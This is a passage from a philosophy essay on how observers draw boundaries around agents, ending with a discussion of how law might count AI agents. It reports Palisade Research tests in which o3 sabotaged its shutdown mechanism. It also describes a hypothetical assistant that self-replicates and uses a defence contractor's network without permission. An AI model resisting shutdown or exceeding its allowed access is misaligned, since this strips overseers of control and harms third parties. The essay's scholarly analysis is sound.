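Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also try to separate what a system does from how an observer interprets it. They argue that some systems compress their own microscopic details into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain those details. An observer compresses the same details into her own variables and uses them to model the system. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because warmth tends to come before a shortage of oxygen in its usual surroundings. If warmth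 stops predicting a shortage, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. The temperature therefore affects the bacterium whether or not a biologist records it.

If Horibe and Suzuki are right, the regress can stop at any system that makes its own distinctions, as the electrician surely does. However, researchers still have to find out which variables a system uses, and Horibe and Suzuki accept that the available measures describe the system from the outside. They also begin with a system that someone has already picked out.

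### Patterns and loops

The regress would be harmless if it made no difference who the observer was. We could ask who checked a sum, who checked the checker, and so on, but every competent checker would get the same total. Dennett's real patterns similarly limit how observers can interpret a system. Any short description of the driver's 100 turns has to mention her office, and nobody can consistently interpret the two-state controller as keeping the room hot.

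This works for the clearest cases. Treating a person as having goals helps almost any observer predict her, while treating a rock that way helps almost none. But the two-state controller's behaviour fitted four goals, and our thermostat had two pairings of boundary and goal. When the patterns leave several options, the answer again depends on who is choosing.

In the 1970s the physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed including the observer in the description. *Second-order cybernetics* studies the people observing a system as well as the system itself. An ordinary cybernetic description of our thermostat covers the sensor, the heater and the room, and a second-order description adds the person who set the dial, chose which variables to record and decided to call the box a controller. The reason for adding this person, as Maturana insisted, is that everything said is said by an observer.

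Including the observer in the description doesn't alone end the regress, because someone has to write that description too. If the electrician writes it, the regress becomes a loop. Her account of the thermostat depends on what she is trying to do, and her account of herself depends on how she deals with things like thermostats, so she can keep revising each in light of the other. Von Foerster thought that such loops could converge, as estimates of the square root of 2 do when each is calculated from the last.

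But those guesses could end at either of two roots, depending on the first guess. Likewise, a description that further revision leaves unchanged may be only one of several such descriptions.

Second-order cybernetics is more convincing as a demand that observers disclose their choices. Von Foerster thought that people who claim to describe things as they are avoid responsibility for their choices. If the electrician reports that she drew the boundary around the control box because she was looking for a faulty switch, others can see that the boundary came from her purpose and try a different one.

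### Declaring the boundary in an experiment

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, make this kind of disclosure part of their method. They draw on earlier work by Zenil and Felipe Abrahão, who treat observation as an interaction between two systems. They say the observer specifies which part of the world to call the agent. The boundary, the scale and the length of observation are part of the experiment's design, as the dose is in a drug trial.

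Their main simulation is a ring of 210 cells, each on or off. Ten neighbouring cells are the candidate agent, and the other 200 are its environment. At every step each cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the two regions can follow different rules. To see what affects what, the researchers flip one cell, run the simulation again from the same starting point and compare the two runs. They then calculate

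α = (X − Y) / (X + Y)

where X measures how much flips inside the region affect the outside, and Y measures how much flips outside affect the inside. If X is 0.3 and Y is 0.1, then α is 0.5, which means that influence runs mostly outward.

Changing the width of the region can reverse the result. For one pair of rules, α was −0.438 when the region was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was 20. But LuValle and colleagues point out that each region has its own rule, so widening the region also gave some cells a new rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the observer's choice of boundary would reverse the result on its own. To test that, someone would have to move the boundary while keeping every cell's rule the same.

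The researchers also have to declare a goal. In another task, a controller receives a random signal of 0 or 1 and has to output the same value. One controller outputs the value stored in its memory, and another outputs the opposite. Their sensors, memories and outputs make errors equally often, so the two controllers carry the same amount of information. But the first succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. If the researchers had asked for the opposite value, these success rates would have been swapped.

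Once LuValle and colleagues have declared these choices, they can prove results that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If the signal is unpredictable and can reach the output only through the controller, anything that does better than chance must carry some information about the signal at every stage. A success rate of 78.8 per cent requires at least about 0.25 bits at each stage.

They also propose, but haven't yet run, a test of how much the boundary matters. We would measure the same system under several boundaries and score how far each result is from a reference result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's robustness would be 1 minus the average distance, so distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give 0.8. A high score would mean that observers who chose different boundaries would get similar results, which is necessary if it isn't to matter who the observer is. But a brick might score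 1, because it does nothing under any boundary. Somebody would also have to decide which boundaries were worth comparing.

### Counting AI agents for the law

The choice of boundary matters more when somebody must be held liable for a mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper models to survey nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. A court would want to know which AI was responsible, but the assistant and its copies might be one agent, 18 agents or parts of a larger agent that includes the other models.

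Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from *thick* identification, which divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They want both because owners often can't predict or supervise what their AIs do, and punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm won't deter much. Penalising the AI might work if the AI changes its behaviour to avoid penalties that would set back its goals. They say this argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

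One example of how to count agents involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her, so a court should treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess while Betty keeps what she gained, so the court has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The number of agents depends on the twins' goals, even though there are two bodies in each case.

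This example shows the pragmatic answer in its strongest form. Deterrence gives the court a reason to count agents by goals instead of bodies, but it doesn't determine in advance how many the court will find, just as the surveyor's interest in heights didn't determine the height of any hill.

Finding out which AIs share a goal is harder. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, the same problem we met with the man who always takes the stairs. They propose to avoid this problem with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and it could hold property and be sued. An AI would need a digital key to act for the company, and the law would treat whatever the AI did with the key as the company's act.

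An AI that held the main key would have a reason to share it only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might spend the company's money on their own projects. Suppose one copy has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy compare prices for cars to the airport, but not buy tickets. Companies that shared their keys carelessly would tend to run out of money, so the companies that survived would mostly have coherent goals.

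The law would draw a boundary around some assets and expect the goals inside to become coherent, which reverses the usual order of finding a goal and then drawing the boundary around it. This is an ingenious way out of the circle, but so far only a proposal. It assumes that AIs will need the company's resources, and that either they can judge one another's goals well enough or competition will remove those that can't. It also starts with a keyholder that already has goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a copy inside the company may care about its own survival as well as the company's, so the agent that the law recognises may contain smaller agents.

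### When two purposes give different counts

Suppose the assistant and its 17 copies have the same owner. Twelve of the 18 share a goal, and each of the other six pursues only its own task. The number of agents we should report depends on why we are counting.

| Purpose | What to count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating the defence contractor | Owners | 1 |
| Deterring another intrusion | Groups with a shared goal | 7 |
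| Stopping the traffic tonight | Running copies | 18 |

These counts don't contradict one another, because they are answers to different questions. For example, European competition law can treat a parent company and its subsidiary as one undertaking, even though company law treats them as two legal persons.

Purposes conflict when a single count has to serve several of them. Suppose a statute allows a fine of up to $1,000 for each agent involved. The maximum fine is then $1,000, $7,000 or $18,000, depending on which count the judge uses, and learning more about the copies won't tell her which to choose. She could ask which purpose matters most, but a pragmatist can answer that only by appealing to some further purpose, such as public safety, and people may disagree about that too. Worley accepts that no purpose has priority until we have adopted one. Ulrich would leave such choices to a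 democratic decision. That is a reasonable way to settle a statute, but someone must decide who can vote before a vote can be held.

Sometimes an observer's purpose requires her to find out how the agent itself would count its copies. Arbel and colleagues discuss 2025 tests in which Palisade Research checked whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. If so, an observer who wants to predict such a model's behavior can't count its copies however she finds convenient.

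Arbel and colleagues deliberately leave out moral questions, which are harder to answer by appeal to an observer's purpose. If the copies could suffer, it would matter whether shutting them all down harmed one being or 18, and we couldn't settle that by asking which number was more useful to us. A pragmatist might reply that the purpose here is to avoid doing harm, but that only gives us a reason to find out how many beings there are, not a way to count them.
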